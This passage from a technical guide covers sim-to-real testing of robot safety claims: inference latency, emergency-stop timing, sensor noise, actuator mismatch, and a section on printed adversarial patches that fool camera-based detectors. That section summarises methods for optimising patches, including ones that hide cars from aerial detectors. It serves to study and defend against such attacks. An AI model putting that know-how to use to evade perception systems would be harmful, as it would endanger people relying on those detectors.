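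### Slow inference in large robot policies

Inference adds little delay for a network as small as the toy car's, but it can be the largest part of the delay for a vision-language-action model, the kind of policy in the earlier robot-arm example. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) puts one computation of π0, a common open model, at about 100 ms on a consumer graphics card, and some other open models at over 300 ms. These models usually produce a chunk, a short sequence of actions, so the robot doesn't need a new computation for every movement. The robot can either pause at the end of each chunk until the next is ready, or compute the next chunk while carrying out the current one, which is called asynchronous inference.

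Pausing can cause failures that the distance calculation misses. In another of Wen and colleagues' simulated tasks, an arm drops a package into a moving basket with an opening 12.2 cm wide. In one test, the basket moved at 0.1 m/s and the delay was 200 ms, so the basket travelled only 2 cm during the delay. Yet the policy succeeded in 48.5% of runs when the arm paused and 81.5% when it kept moving. The pauses cut the arm's average approach speed by about a third, so it fell behind the basket.

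Asynchronous inference can also go wrong. *Homeward* (2026), which studies policies whose camera view differs from the one in training, simulated both approaches with a quarter-second delay. With the paper's own method, pausing changed success by between −3.7 and +1.2 points. When unmodified policies acted on old observations with no correction, success fell by 15 to 48 points because the arm repeated movements it had already made. Wen and colleagues avoid this by skipping actions in each new chunk whose scheduled time has passed. A team can find and fix this kind of scheduling error entirely in software, provided the simulated clock keeps running during inference.

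Zhu and colleagues found that pausing did more harm on physical UR5e arms, in tasks such as inserting a power connector. Their starting policy did poorly with pauses, and further training was slower or failed. Their asynchronous method reached nearly 100% success after 100 to 125 training episodes. The tasks and policies were different from those in *Homeward*, so these results don't establish that simulators understate the harm of pausing. Testing that would require running the same policy on the same task, with and without pauses, in simulation and on hardware.

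Latency figures also don't carry over reliably from one computer to another. *DynamicVLA* (2026) introduces a policy for handling moving objects and reports an inference time of 226 ms on one graphics card. *RAVEL* (2026) reports a median of 370.7 ms for the same model configuration on a different card, with 5% of computations taking longer than 433.5 ms. *RAVEL* also reports lower success rates than *DynamicVLA*, probably in part because inference was slower.

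The *DynamicVLA* tests with added delay suggest why. The policy produces 20 actions at a time, and its performance held steady until the delay exceeded about ten actions, when the robot began to run out of actions and wait. Converted roughly from the original timing, the slower median is just under ten actions and the 95th percentile is over eleven. Someone looking only at the median would have concluded that the policy was keeping up. This measurement requires the computer that will run the policy, but not a robot.

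### Emergency stops

An emergency stop turns latency directly into distance. *A3P5 NEMESIS Integrated Rover Design for Environmental Reconnaissance and Robotic Sampling* (2026) uses this formula for the clearance a small rover needs:

d = vT + v² / (2a) + m

Here v is the speed, T is the latency before braking starts, a is the deceleration and m is a safety margin. At 0.4 m/s, with a latency of 0.3 s, a deceleration of 0.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.15 m, the clearance is 0.12 + 0.16 + 0.15 = 0.43 m. Doubling the speed would increase the clearance to 1.03 m, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

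Data sheets give only some of these numbers. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) breaks down the time from a person crossing a light curtain to the robot coming to rest. The curtain takes 11 ms, according to its data sheet. The wireless safety message takes 30 to 39 ms, with an upper bound of 192 ms, and the robot's controller takes another 5 to 20 ms to receive it. The mechanical stop, measured from synchronised video, takes 0.3 to 1.0 s. The paper puts the worst case at about 1.1 s, although using the upper bound for the wireless message would bring it to just over 1.2 s. A simulator that modelled every message perfectly but assumed that the robot stops at once would omit most of this time.

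The mechanical stopping time has to be measured on the target system, or on something with the same brakes, mass and load. A timer is easier to test on a cheap rig, but even a timer that works can allow a lot of movement. The toy car's watchdog waits 500 ms for a new command, so at 0.7 m/s the car would travel 35 cm before the watchdog even set its speed to zero.

It is also important to check what a stop test timed. *Athena* (2026) describes an open-hardware rescue robot and reports switching its remote emergency stop a thousand times in each of five situations, including through a building wall. The timing ran from the release of the stop to the return of power. This measures the radio link well, but it doesn't show how long a moving robot takes to come to rest.

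A software stop can also get stuck in the kind of blocked queue that Singh and colleagues warn about. If a damaged picture blocks the queue for two seconds, a stop command that arrives just after the picture waits those two seconds, even if the same command takes 10 ms when the program is idle.

A software stop in the same queue is therefore not independent protection. Suppose the controller stalls dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and the stop fails once in 100 uses. If the two failures are independent, they coincide about once in 100,000 hours. If the same blocked queue causes both, they coincide once in 1,000 hours, which is as often as the controller would stall dangerously with no stop at all.

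*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes a robot that went out of radio range just before a stop command could reach it. Its motor controller kept executing the last message it had. No change to the operator's software could have helped, because the robot was no longer receiving anything. The fix was a watchdog timer on the motor controller's own board. *TriFinger* (2020), an open-source robot with three fingers, has a similar timer that shuts down the motors if the main computer crashes. Both timers stop the robot when messages cease, so no stop message has to arrive.

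Cutting the power is more independent, but it isn't always safe. The two-armed robot in *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) has a software stop that holds the arms in position and a separate stop that cuts the power, after which mechanical brakes hold the joints. An arm without brakes could drop whatever it was carrying, and a quadrotor would fall.

Some of this testing can be done in software. A team can run the deployed message-handling code against a simulated robot, fill the queue, send a stop command and time the response. If the stop command waits behind the other messages, the team has found the fault without a rig. The physical tests recommended in the rover design cover old commands, a lost receiver, low voltage and a controller reset, and measure both the detection time and the actual stopping motion.

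### Measuring latency and putting it back into the simulator

A useful log records when the camera captured each picture, when the computer received it, when inference started and finished, when the motor controller received the command, and when the motor or wheel first responded. These times have to share a clock. If two computers' clocks differ by 20 ms, the log will show a 20 ms delay that doesn't exist, or hide one that does. Filming the wheel alongside a light that turns on with the command gives an independent check. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, also logs both the requested action and the action applied, which reveals commands that the system clipped, rejected or held back.

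The team should take these measurements with all the usual programs running and normal traffic on the network, and report the median, the 95th and 99th percentiles, and the maximum. An average can hide the long delays that matter most for safety, as it would on the toy car's return link.

A short log can miss rare delays. The toy car's log covers 528 frames. If the frames were independent, delays longer than the worst one recorded could affect up to about 0.57% of frames, at 95% confidence. At ten decisions a second, such delays could occur as often as about once every 18 seconds. Long delays also tend to come in bursts, which makes a short log even less reliable.

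To reproduce the delays, a simulation has to keep its world moving while the policy computes. *Roboclock* (2026) saves the simulation's state and freezes it while timing the policy. It then restores the state and runs the physics forward for the measured time plus a fixed control delay, keeping the old commands in force until the new actions take effect. This keeps the simulator's own computing time out of the result. Letting the simulator run during inference is less reliable unless the experimenter corrects for its speed. At half of real speed, for example, the simulated world advances only 50 ms during a 100 ms computation. *Reflex* (2026) describes a conversion for this.

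Rounding can also change the delay. Wen and colleagues use 72.8 ms as the inference time of one policy on an onboard computer. In a simulator with 50 ms control steps, this becomes 50 ms if rounded to the nearest step, as in one of the methods in *The Speedup Paradox* (2026), or 100 ms if rounded up, as in *FoveaWAM*. Rounding up is right for a robot that accepts new commands only at the start of each step. The choice matters less when steps are shorter.

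One number isn't enough to describe jitter. Drawing each delay at random from the log reproduces the logged percentiles but breaks up bursts of long delays. Replaying whole stretches of the log preserves the bursts, along with any tendency for the camera and the network to be slow at the same time. The log also needs to include an end-to-end time for every cycle, because the 95th percentiles of the separate parts generally don't add up to the 95th percentile of the total.

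The team can then increase the delay in the calibrated simulator, from zero to well beyond the longest delay they measured, and see where the safety result changes. A few settings may be enough. Wen and colleagues fitted a simple model to simulated runs at 0, 100 and 200 ms, and it predicted success rates at 50, 150 and 250 ms with a typical error of 5.7 percentage points.

If the safety result holds well past the longest measured delay, a rig built only to test timing would add almost nothing. The same is true if the system fails at the median delay, because simulation has already exposed a problem that the team needs to fix. Hardware is most useful when the result changes between the 95th percentile and the maximum measured delay. The claim then depends on how often long delays occur and whether they come in bursts, so more hours of logging could change the conclusion.

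This reasoning works only if the measurements describe the target system. A log from the toy car's Wi-Fi link can calibrate a simulator of that car, but a delivery robot with a different radio and computer needs its own log. A new graphics card, a software update or a busier network is a reason to measure again. If the claim includes an emergency stop, the team also needs to measure the physical stopping time, even if the simulator reproduces the other delays well.

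## Checking whether sensing matters

Sensor measurements can be wrong even when they arrive on time. A team can often check whether such errors matter without a moving robot, by running the system on recordings from a real sensor. Recordings work best when the system's output doesn't affect the next measurement, as with a detector that only labels pictures. They are less useful for a car that steers by camera, because one wrong steering command changes every later picture.

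### How real readings differ from simulated ones

Many simulators use additive noise, which means they add noise of a fixed width to the true value, whatever that value is. In real sensors, the size of the noise often depends on what the sensor is measuring. A camera pixel counts photons, and a count that averages N varies by about √N from one picture to the next. A bright pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 100, or 1%, while a dark pixel that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. If a simulator uses a fixed spread of 100 photons, the noise is right for the bright pixel but ten times too large for the dark one.

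Other departures have nothing to do with random noise.

| Departure | What happens | How to simulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-dependent noise | The spread of the readings changes with the true value | Make the spread a function of the true value |
| Saturation | Readings stop at a limit while the true value keeps rising | Cut off readings at the limit |
| Motion blur | Things move while the camera gathers light | Average several simulated frames into each picture |
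| Drift | Readings shift slowly although the true value stays the same | Add an offset that wanders over time |
| Miscalibration | Every reading is off by a fixed amount or proportion | Give each sensor its own constant offset and scale |
| Dropped readings | A reading goes missing, or the last one repeats | Hold the old value for as long as the logged gaps last |

Most of the fixes in the last column take little programming, but it is harder to know which ones a particular sensor needs and how large to make them. It also helps to separate random errors from constant ones, because averaging a hundred independent readings cuts random noise to a tenth but does not correct a distance sensor that always reads 5 cm too far.

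Motion blur is easy to estimate in advance. If the toy car drives at 0.7 m/s and its camera has a 20 ms exposure, the car moves 1.4 cm during each picture. Where one pixel covers 2 mm of floor, the blur is seven pixels long, which could hide a thin lane marking. At 0.15 m/s, the blur would be only 1.5 pixels long.

### The causal chambers

Researchers studying how algorithms cope with real measurements need to know the right answer for each measurement, but real data rarely includes it. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled devices built to provide those answers.

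The light tunnel has a light source at one end and a camera at the other. The computer sets the brightness of the red, green and blue light. Two polarizers sit between the source and the camera, and motors can turn them. Each polarizer lets through light vibrating in one direction, so most light gets through when the two line up and little does when they are at right angles. Other sensors measure the light before, between and after the polarizers. In the wind tunnel, two fans push air past barometers, a motor opens and closes a hatch, and a microphone picks up the noise.

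The computer can set 32 of the light tunnel's 41 numerical and categorical variables, and 21 of the wind tunnel's 32. The rest are sensor readings. The light tunnel takes up to 10 measurements a second and the wind tunnel up to 7. Ten a second gives 864,000 rows a day, while the number of pictures is in the tens of thousands. These rates provide enough data to study noise but are too slow to study latency, because the toy car's median delay of 59.5 ms is shorter than the gap of at least 100 ms between measurements.

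The computer sets the inputs, so it has a record of the brightness and polarizer settings behind every picture. To show which variables affect which, the team drew a graph for each chamber based on its physics and design. An arrow from X to Y means that changing X changes the distribution of later readings of Y. The team then tested each arrow with a randomised experiment. The computer picks one of two values for X with equal probability, keeps the other inputs fixed, waits, records Y and repeats. If the two sets of Y readings differ by more than chance would explain, the data support the arrow.

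All the arrows in the light tunnel's standard graph passed with p-values below 10⁻¹¹. In the wind tunnel, the arrow from the exhaust fan to the barometer at the air intake had a p-value of 0.082, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The fan changes that reading by only a few pascals, and the team collected the data on a windy day in Zurich, when outside pressure fluctuated by about 100 pascals. A more powerful test on the same data gave a p-value of 0.029, although choosing a second test after seeing the first result makes this one less convincing. The graph is also incomplete by design, so a missing arrow doesn't prove there is no effect.

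The chambers have ordinary sensors, and the team documented several of their faults. The two barometers inside the wind tunnel disagree by about 7.1 pascals because of small manufacturing differences. The sensor that measures a polarizer's angle saturates at its lowest voltage setting and returns the same number at every angle. When the computer cuts a fan's power, the fan stops producing a speed signal, and the log repeats the last measured speed while the fan slows to a stop.

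A monitor that relied on this log would report that the fan was still running. That would only be a false alarm, but the same behaviour could hide a real problem. If a wire came loose while the fan was turning slowly, the log would keep showing a low speed even if the fan then sped up. A simulator that supplies the fan's true speed would not reproduce either error.

Making a sensor more precise can cause a model that relies on it to fail. The team trained a neural network to estimate the position of the wind tunnel's hatch from a short curve of pressure readings. During training, the barometer averaged four readings for each measurement. The team then raised this to eight, which made the measurements more precise. The network failed, even though the new curves looked almost the same as the old ones. A researcher could simulate this change in a few minutes, but would first have to suspect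 that it might matter.

A second experiment shows one way to make a system less fragile. It compared several simple linear models that predicted one light sensor's reading. The model that used only the three brightness settings, which directly cause the reading, was the most stable when conditions changed. Models that also used other sensors were more accurate in the original conditions but did worse after changes that affected those sensors.

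### One method that needed real images to fail

Causal representation learning is meant to recover the underlying causes of raw data from the data alone. In the light tunnel, this means working out the brightness and polarizer settings from pictures and sensor readings. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three such methods on the tunnel. These were not safety experiments, but a similar problem arises when a monitor has to infer a machine's state from a camera.

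Contrastive CRL compares data from different environments. In one environment, the three brightness settings and two polarizer angles varied according to a fixed set of rules. In each of five others, the computer also shifted the average of one of these inputs. The method had to recover all five inputs from a total of 60,000 pictures, without access to the inputs' values.

The team then repeated the test with a deterministic simulator, which always produces the same picture from the same inputs. For the images, the simulator was a small neural network trained on 108,900 real pictures from the tunnel. The main score was the mean correlation between each recovered input and the true input it was matched to, so a perfect score is 1.

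| Data | Mean correlation | Errors in the recovered graph |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 0.285 | 7.6 |
| Simulated images | 0.891 | 2.0 |

The figures are averages over five training runs, and a reversed arrow counts as two errors. On the real images, the five runs produced very different graphs. A search over training settings made little difference.

The team concludes that the method is highly sensitive to noise. The method's theory covers noiseless images and could extend to additive noise, but its code does not account for noise. The noise in the tunnel is not additive. The light source flickers 2,000 times a second, the camera and sensors introduce their own noise, and the polarizer angles change the relative strength of these two sources. The noise therefore depends partly on the inputs that the method is trying to recover. The team suggests that the method may fail because it has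 to detect small shifts in those inputs, which noise can hide.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate noise completely, because the simulated pictures also lack some of the fine detail created by light reflecting off the polarizer frames. The paper doesn't report a test that would separate the two, such as averaging a hundred real pictures at each setting. Averaging would reduce independent noise to about a tenth and keep most of the reflections, so if the score rose towards 0.891, noise would be the likely cause.

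### Two methods that failed in software too

The other two methods' weaknesses also appeared in simulation, so hardware was not needed to find them. CITRIS, which learns from sequences of changing inputs, scored 0.092 on the real data and 0.120 on the simulated data, where 1 would be perfect. The multiview method, which compares pictures with readings from other sensors, recovered the colours of the light reasonably well but missed the polarizer angles, and its results were about the same on real and simulated data. When the team trained the same image network on the correct angles, it predicted them almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.993 (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for), so the pictures did contain that information.

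Most of the methods in the study already failed on simple synthetic data. Gamella, Bing and Runge describe this as a reproducibility problem, because the methods depend heavily on network design, data preparation and other choices. CITRIS and its variants had previously done well on several visually complex synthetic datasets. The new simulated data was enough to reveal the weakness, with little or no contribution from physical noise.

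The simulator needed real pictures for its training, so this result did not come entirely from software. But the tunnel's images are simple, and a simulator built from equations might well have exposed the same failures. A team that tested in software first would have found two of the three problems before taking any new physical measurements.

Some later work has used the chambers in this order. *CIDER-FM* (2026) introduces a model that estimates cause and effect from several kinds of experimental data. It compares seven combinations of data using a deterministic simulator of the light tunnel, fixes the choice, and then tests it on real measurements, so the real data can't influence the design. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results on two light-tunnel tasks from a model trained entirely on synthetic data. The physical data confirmed what the synthetic tests had suggested, which is useful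 evidence even though it didn't change the conclusion.

The recordings and blueprints are free, so a team can repeat many of these tests without paying to build a chamber.

### Finding the cause by replacement

The comparison between the real and simulated tunnel is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a process to see what that part contributes. A team can use the same procedure to find out whether a sensor caused a failure:

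1. Run the system on real data and record the failure, with every input and setting.
2. Replace one part of the real process with a simulated equivalent. Fit the replacement on separate data, so that it doesn't simply reproduce the test.
3. Run the same system again with the same inputs and settings, several times if its training involves chance.
4. If the failure disappears, look for whatever the replacement left out. If it remains, look for a fault that both versions share.
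5. Add the suspected cause to the simulation and check that the failure returns.

The last step guards against the problem with the smoothed reflections, since a replacement usually changes more than one thing. If a failure remains at the fourth step, that doesn't show that the sensor is harmless, because a system can have two faults and either may be enough to break it. Gamella, Bing and Runge say, for example, that the failures of CITRIS and the multiview method could come from a mixture of noise and training problems.

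On the toy car, a team could start with the position estimate, which was about a metre off after a loop. If the car leaves its route, the team can rerun the test with the true position from an overhead camera in place of the estimate. If the car then stays on the route, the error in the estimate is the likely cause. The team can add a similar error to the simulator and repeat the test there many times.

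### An equation that survived only the wrong noise

A researcher can add noise to a simulator and still miss a failure if it is the wrong kind of noise. *The Causal Chambers* includes a test of symbolic regression, in which a program searches for an equation that fits some data. One task was to rediscover Malus' law, which describes how much light passes through two polarizers:

I = β₁ cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

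Here I is the light intensity after the filters, θ₁ and θ₂ are the filters' angles, and β₀ is the light that leaks through when the filters are at right angles. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₀ = 0.1, for example, the intensity is 1 when the filters line up, 0.55 at 45 degrees and 0.1 at 90.

Gamella and colleagues ran the program five times on 1,000 real measurements, each time from a different random starting point. The runs produced five different equations that fit the data about equally well. The team then made synthetic data by fitting Malus' law to the measurements and adding Gaussian noise. On this data, the program recovered the correct law in every run.

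The failure is surprising because the law fits the real measurements closely, with an R² of 0.99 at the brightness used in the test, and the measurements weren't especially noisy. Either some feature of the real noise or small departures from the law made the program fail, but the experiment doesn't show which. A researcher could find out by computing the difference between each measurement and the law's prediction, shuffling those differences among measurements at similar light levels, and adding them to the synthetic data.

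The wrong equations also fitted well, so a researcher who judged the program by its fit would not have noticed the problem. Similarly, a safety monitor could pass every accuracy test for the wrong reason and then fail when conditions change.

When the task was instead to recover Bernoulli's principle from the wind tunnel's pressure readings, the program's equations varied from run to run on both the real and the synthetic data. A simulated test would have been enough to show that the program was unreliable on this task.

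### Printed patterns that fool cameras

The sensor errors discussed so far are unintentional. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misreads it. The first ones changed the pixels of stored images, but someone who wants to fool a passing robot can rarely do that. A printed pattern is more practical, but the printer, distance, viewing angle and light all alter it before it reaches the model.

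Early work left it unclear how much of the effect would survive. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, credit Kurakin and colleagues with one of the first demonstrations that altered images can still fool a model after someone prints and photographs them. They add that changes in viewpoint and surroundings may weaken the effect. Later researchers designed patterns to tolerate these changes. A method called expectation over transformation, which Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, trace to Athalye and colleagues, looks for the pattern δ with the lowest average loss:

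δ* = argmin over δ of E[L(T(δ))]

T is a randomly chosen change, such as a rotation or dimmer lighting, E is the average over those changes, and L is low when the attack works. In effect, the attacker optimises the pattern inside a simulator of the printer and camera. A physical test is most informative if that simulator leaves out something important.

A team can check some limits, such as resolution, before printing anything. Shrestha and colleagues studied decals for the roofs of vehicles seen from the air. Their pattern had 256 dots along each 2 m side, and each camera pixel covered 5.6 cm of the scene. The whole decal was about 36 pixels wide, so each pixel averaged about seven dots in each direction. A team could therefore conclude without a physical test that any attack that depended on detail smaller than a pixel would fail at that height.

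The effect of the printer's limited range of colours was harder to predict. The team printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure what their printer could produce. They then designed two sets of patterns with identical settings, except that one set was limited to printable colours, and tested both in simulated images. Using this inexpensive measurement changed the simulated results in both directions. The printable patterns were stronger against three of six models that label every pixel with one of a fixed set of categories. They were weaker against another pixel-labelling model that takes text descriptions and against two of four object detectors.

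Hardware changed the ranking of attacks in Woo and Lee's experiments. They tried to hide cars from an aerial detector with either a patch on the roof or long strips on the ground around the car. In digital images, the strips worked best, cutting the detector's confidence that an object was present by 85.51% on average. In physical tests, the roof patch was more effective and more reliable, which they attribute to the patch being more consistently visible, so a defender who relied on the digital ranking would have prepared for the wrong attack. Adding simulated weather while designing the patches didn't reliably help and sometimes made them worse, so adding variation to a simulator does not always make it more useful.

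Physical tests of aerial attacks have had mixed results. Shrestha and colleagues cite Du and colleagues, who fooled an overhead detector with patches on and near cars, and Hartnett and colleagues, who found such attacks much harder than earlier studies had suggested. The printed decals that Shrestha's team tested had no detectable effect, but the test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate found in simulation, because it put an upper limit of 13.3% on the physical rate.

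If an attack never succeeds in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is worth calculating before a physical test. With 21 trials it is 13.3%. Getting it below 12.1% takes 24 trials, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299. Photographs of the same decal from nearly the same position are not independent, so a test that relies on them would need more photographs than these figures.

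The trials also need a control. Shrestha and colleagues found that much of the apparent success of attacks on object detectors came just from placing an object on the vehicle, so they compared each decal with another of the same size. Without this comparison, a team could mistake an ordinary weakness, such as a detector that misses cars with luggage on the roof, for an effect of the pattern.

At ground level, the evidence that printed attacks can work is stronger. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports high success rates for patches worn by people, with 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. The attack worked best when the person faced the camera and still worked acceptably at 30 degrees to either side. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports some effect even at extreme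 angles but describes physical performance as erratic. It gives losses in the camera and the surrounding light as possible reasons.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 types of printed patch at 3, 6 and 9 m, in five levels of light and at many angles. The attacks weakened in brighter light and at greater distances, with the detector's average precision, a measure of its accuracy, rising from 60% to 85% by 9 m. Defences that worked on digital images generally worked on the printed patches too, so the physical test changed little for most of them. The exception was PAD, which could find and remove patches but also tended to mistake people for patches. Many other defences did better in the physical test.

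How much a team needs to print therefore depends on its claim. To show that an attack is a practical threat, the team should print the pattern and photograph it under realistic conditions. To support a claim that a detector is safe from printed attacks, the team would usually learn more by searching many patterns in a calibrated simulator and printing the strongest few. Those few should be of different kinds, because Woo and Lee's best digital attack wasn't their best physical one.

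### A checklist for sensing

These questions help a team judge whether a safety claim depends on sensor behaviour:

1. Where do sensor readings enter the experiment? They may feed the system, its monitor, its reward or the final score. If the simulator supplies exact values where the target system would use a sensor, the team needs to test the effect of that difference.
2. How does the sensor's error compare with the safety margin?
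3. Does the error change across the conditions in the claim? Record the real sensor while the scene stays fixed, in dim and bright light or at low and high values, and compare both the averages and the spreads.
4. What does the system receive when the sensor fails? Disconnect it, block it and push it past its limit, then check whether the log shows an error, a constant value or the last good reading.
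5. Does the conclusion survive when the team adds the measured errors to the simulator, first one at a time and then together? As with delays, a conclusion that also survives much larger errors gives little reason to build a rig.
6. Could someone gain by fooling the sensor? If so, random noise is a poor test, and the team should search for harmful inputs deliberately.
7. Does the test use the target system's own sensor, with the same settings and software? If not, the result may not carry over.

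## Checking whether actuators and unmodelled physics matter

A controller can have accurate, recent sensor readings and still produce the wrong movement, because actuators rarely do exactly what a controller commands. A team can check much of this mismatch with one motor on a bench before building a complete rig.

### From a command to a movement

When a controller commands a robot's elbow to turn ten degrees, the motor driver converts the command into a current, and the motor produces a torque roughly proportional to the current. The driver has a maximum current, so beyond some point a larger command produces no more torque, an effect called saturation.

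The torque must then overcome friction. If the joint sticks until the torque reaches 0.2 N·m, and the controller applies 30 N·m per radian of error, the joint can rest up to 0.2 / 30 = 0.0067 radians from its target, or about 0.4 degrees. Gears also have backlash, a small gap between the teeth that the motor must cross whenever it reverses. With one degree of backlash, the tip of a 30 cm arm can move about 5 mm while the motor stays still.

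Other effects build up over minutes or months. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.39% per degree Celsius, so a motor winding that warms by 50 degrees has about 20% more resistance, and its maximum torque at a given voltage falls by about 16%. If a battery has an internal resistance of 0.05 ohms, its output drops by half a volt when the motors draw 10 amps. Wear widens the gaps between gear teeth. A rig may therefore behave differently on its fiftieth run than on its first, and a simulator that omits these effects won't reproduce the change.

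Contact is especially hard to model. When a gripper hits a table, the force can peak within a few milliseconds, and the peak depends on how stiff both surfaces are. Many simulators let objects overlap slightly and then push them apart, so the simulated force depends partly on settings chosen to keep the calculation stable.

As with latency, whether any of these errors matters depends on the margin in the claim.

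### Writing the mismatch as a formula

Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, express the actuator gap for one joint as

ΔP(s) = P_real(s) / P_sim(s) − 1 = (I_sim s + D) / (J_real s + d_real) − 1

P describes how far the joint turns in response to a torque, on the real robot or in the simulator. The variable s represents how quickly the motion changes and is near zero for slow movements and large for fast ones. I_sim and J_real are the simulated and real inertia, the joint's resistance to changes in speed. D and d_real are the simulated and real damping, a resistance that grows with speed. ΔP is zero if the simulated inertia and damping match the real values, and 1 if the real joint responds twice as strongly as the simulated one.

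For one geared servo, the paper gives a real inertia of 0.0152 and a real damping of 1.0 in standard units, while the simulator uses 0.1 and 3.46. In very slow movements only damping matters, so the relative mismatch is ΔP = 3.46 / 1.0 − 1 = 2.46. In very fast movements only inertia matters, so ΔP = 0.1 / 0.0152 − 1 ≈ 5.6. The same torque would therefore move the real joint about 3.5 times as far as the simulated one when the motion is slow, and about 6.6 times as far when it is fast. The mismatch is this large because the team chose the simulated values to give a convenient response and did not try to match the servo.

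The formula covers only inertia and damping. The paper treats friction, outside loads and cogging (the uneven pull of a motor's magnets) as separate disturbances. The formula also omits backlash, saturation and delay, so a small ΔP doesn't show that a simulator models an actuator well.

To reduce the gap between simulation and hardware, Yamamori's team changed the controller on each joint so that the real motor would behave like the simulated one. Most teams would correct the simulator instead. Part of the new controller calculates the torque that should produce the simulated response, and the rest measures the remaining error and corrects it. The team tested it on a seven-joint arm that traced a figure of eight. Over five runs, the arm strayed an average of 37 mm from its simulated path with the servos' factory controller, 4.7 mm with a simple hand-tuned controller, and 1.3 mm with the full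 method.

The simple tuned controller removed about 87% of the original error, so a large gap on a new rig is a reason to check the servo's settings before blaming its gears. The full method helps a simulated policy work on a robot, but it would be a poor choice for a rig meant to reveal actuator problems, because it hides the differences the team is looking for. It also works only within the motor's speed and torque limits, and Yamamori and colleagues leave open whether it extends to strongly nonlinear hardware.

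### A 300-dollar robot dog

Cheap servos make these problems easier to see. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus, 2026) studied the Mini Pupper 2, a four-legged robot that costs about 300 dollars. Its servos cost 8 dollars each, compared with 200 to 500 dollars for the brushless motors on research robots. The Mini Pupper's servos report their position but give no usable reading of speed or torque.

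The team commanded a servo to swing back and forth in a sine wave at 1 to 10 Hz (swings per second) and recorded its actual motion. They measured the delay by shifting one curve along the other until the two lined up, and found a constant 76 ms from 1 to 6 Hz. The same recordings showed how well the servo kept up with the commands, known as its tracking bandwidth. Tracking got worse above 3 Hz. This test needs a servo, its control board and a log, but no robot.

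The team then trained walking policies in a simulator with a delay of 66 to 86 ms. They compared a feedforward network, which uses only its current inputs, with an LSTM, a GRU and a Transformer, all of which can also use earlier inputs.

| Network | Learned to walk in simulation? | Inputs from real sensors on the robot | Settings tuned by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Yes | 6 of 60 | 1 |
| Feedforward | Only when the team made training harder in stages | 15 of 60 | 6 or more |
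| GRU | No | Not deployed | Not deployed |
| Transformer | No | Not deployed | Not deployed |

Delay also affected the LSTM less. When the team delayed the joint readings by another 320 ms, the LSTM's thigh commands kept an amplitude of 0.49, while the feedforward network's shrank to 0.16. The readings came from the simulator, so the test doesn't show that the robot would stay upright with that much extra delay.

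When noise in the joint readings exceeded about 0.2 radians, both networks kept closer to their normal gait without the readings than with them. The real position readings had noise of 0.101 radians, so they were still slightly useful. But the robot had to estimate speed by subtracting positions measured 40 ms apart, which makes the noise much worse. If the errors are independent, the expected noise in the speed is √2 × 0.101 / 0.04, or about 3.6 radians per second, and the team measured 3.17. They ended up running the LSTM without any real joint readings, using the robot's tilt and rotation sensors and a prediction of where the joints should be.

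The physical robot also showed that its servos responded differently from joint to joint and at different points in the stride, which the calibrated simulator had missed. Although the team had measured the delay correctly, the simulator's servo model was wrong by between 0.1 radians and 1.8 radians (over 100 degrees), depending on the joint. A small network for each joint, fitted to only 390 samples, reduced the error to between 0.003 and 0.03 radians.

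In simulation, the LSTM's gait ran at 5.3 Hz, too fast for the servos to follow well. On the robot, the team halved the rate of commands and smoothed them, and the gait slowed to 2.8 Hz. The robot walked forwards, backwards and sideways and turned on command. However, slowing and smoothing the commands also removed quick corrections that the network had made in simulation. A simulated test could therefore overstate how well this policy recovers from a push.

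### Facts about actuators and facts about cheap servos

Some of these findings apply to actuators generally. Every actuator has a speed beyond which it can't follow commands, and estimating speed from noisy positions always amplifies the noise. Two nominally identical motors also often respond differently. A researcher could expect all of these effects on a much more expensive robot, although they may be too small to matter.

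The 76 ms delay is specific to this robot. Weddington and colleagues attribute it to the serial link through the robot's microcontroller, so a different control board might reduce it without changing the motors. They put the delay of a typical research motor at under 5 ms. At 2.8 Hz, each stride takes 357 ms, so a 76 ms delay is 21% of the stride and a 5 ms delay is 1.4%. Ignoring joint readings made sense on the Mini Pupper but would probably be a mistake on a robot with fast motors and good sensors.

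The ranking of the networks may not be evidence about actuators. The team thinks the LSTM did best because its memory can carry an old command forward unchanged, which suits a fixed delay. That's plausible, but they also cite a humanoid project in which a Transformer did about 7% better than an LSTM, with far more computing power. The GRU and the Transformer failed in simulation, within one training budget, so the robot contributed only the delay to that result.

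A team that finds a failure on a cheap rig can use the same replacement test as for a sensor to check whether the rig's actuators caused it. The team reproduces the failure in a simulator with the rig's measured delay, speed limit and noise, then switches to the target system's values. If the failure disappears when the delay drops from 76 ms to 5 ms, the cheap servo caused it. If the failure remains, the target system may have the same problem. The test only works if the simulator can reproduce the failure, which it may not if the cause is something like the differences between joints.

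Simulated actuators can also be weaker and slower than real ones. In *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026) trained a two-wheeled robot called DoubleBee to climb steps with help from tilting propellers. The simulated propellers could lift only about half the robot's weight, while the real ones could lift 1.16 times its weight. The servos that tilt them turned at up to 2 radians per second in simulation and 10 in reality. The team dealt with these differences partly by slowing the real servos to match the simulator.

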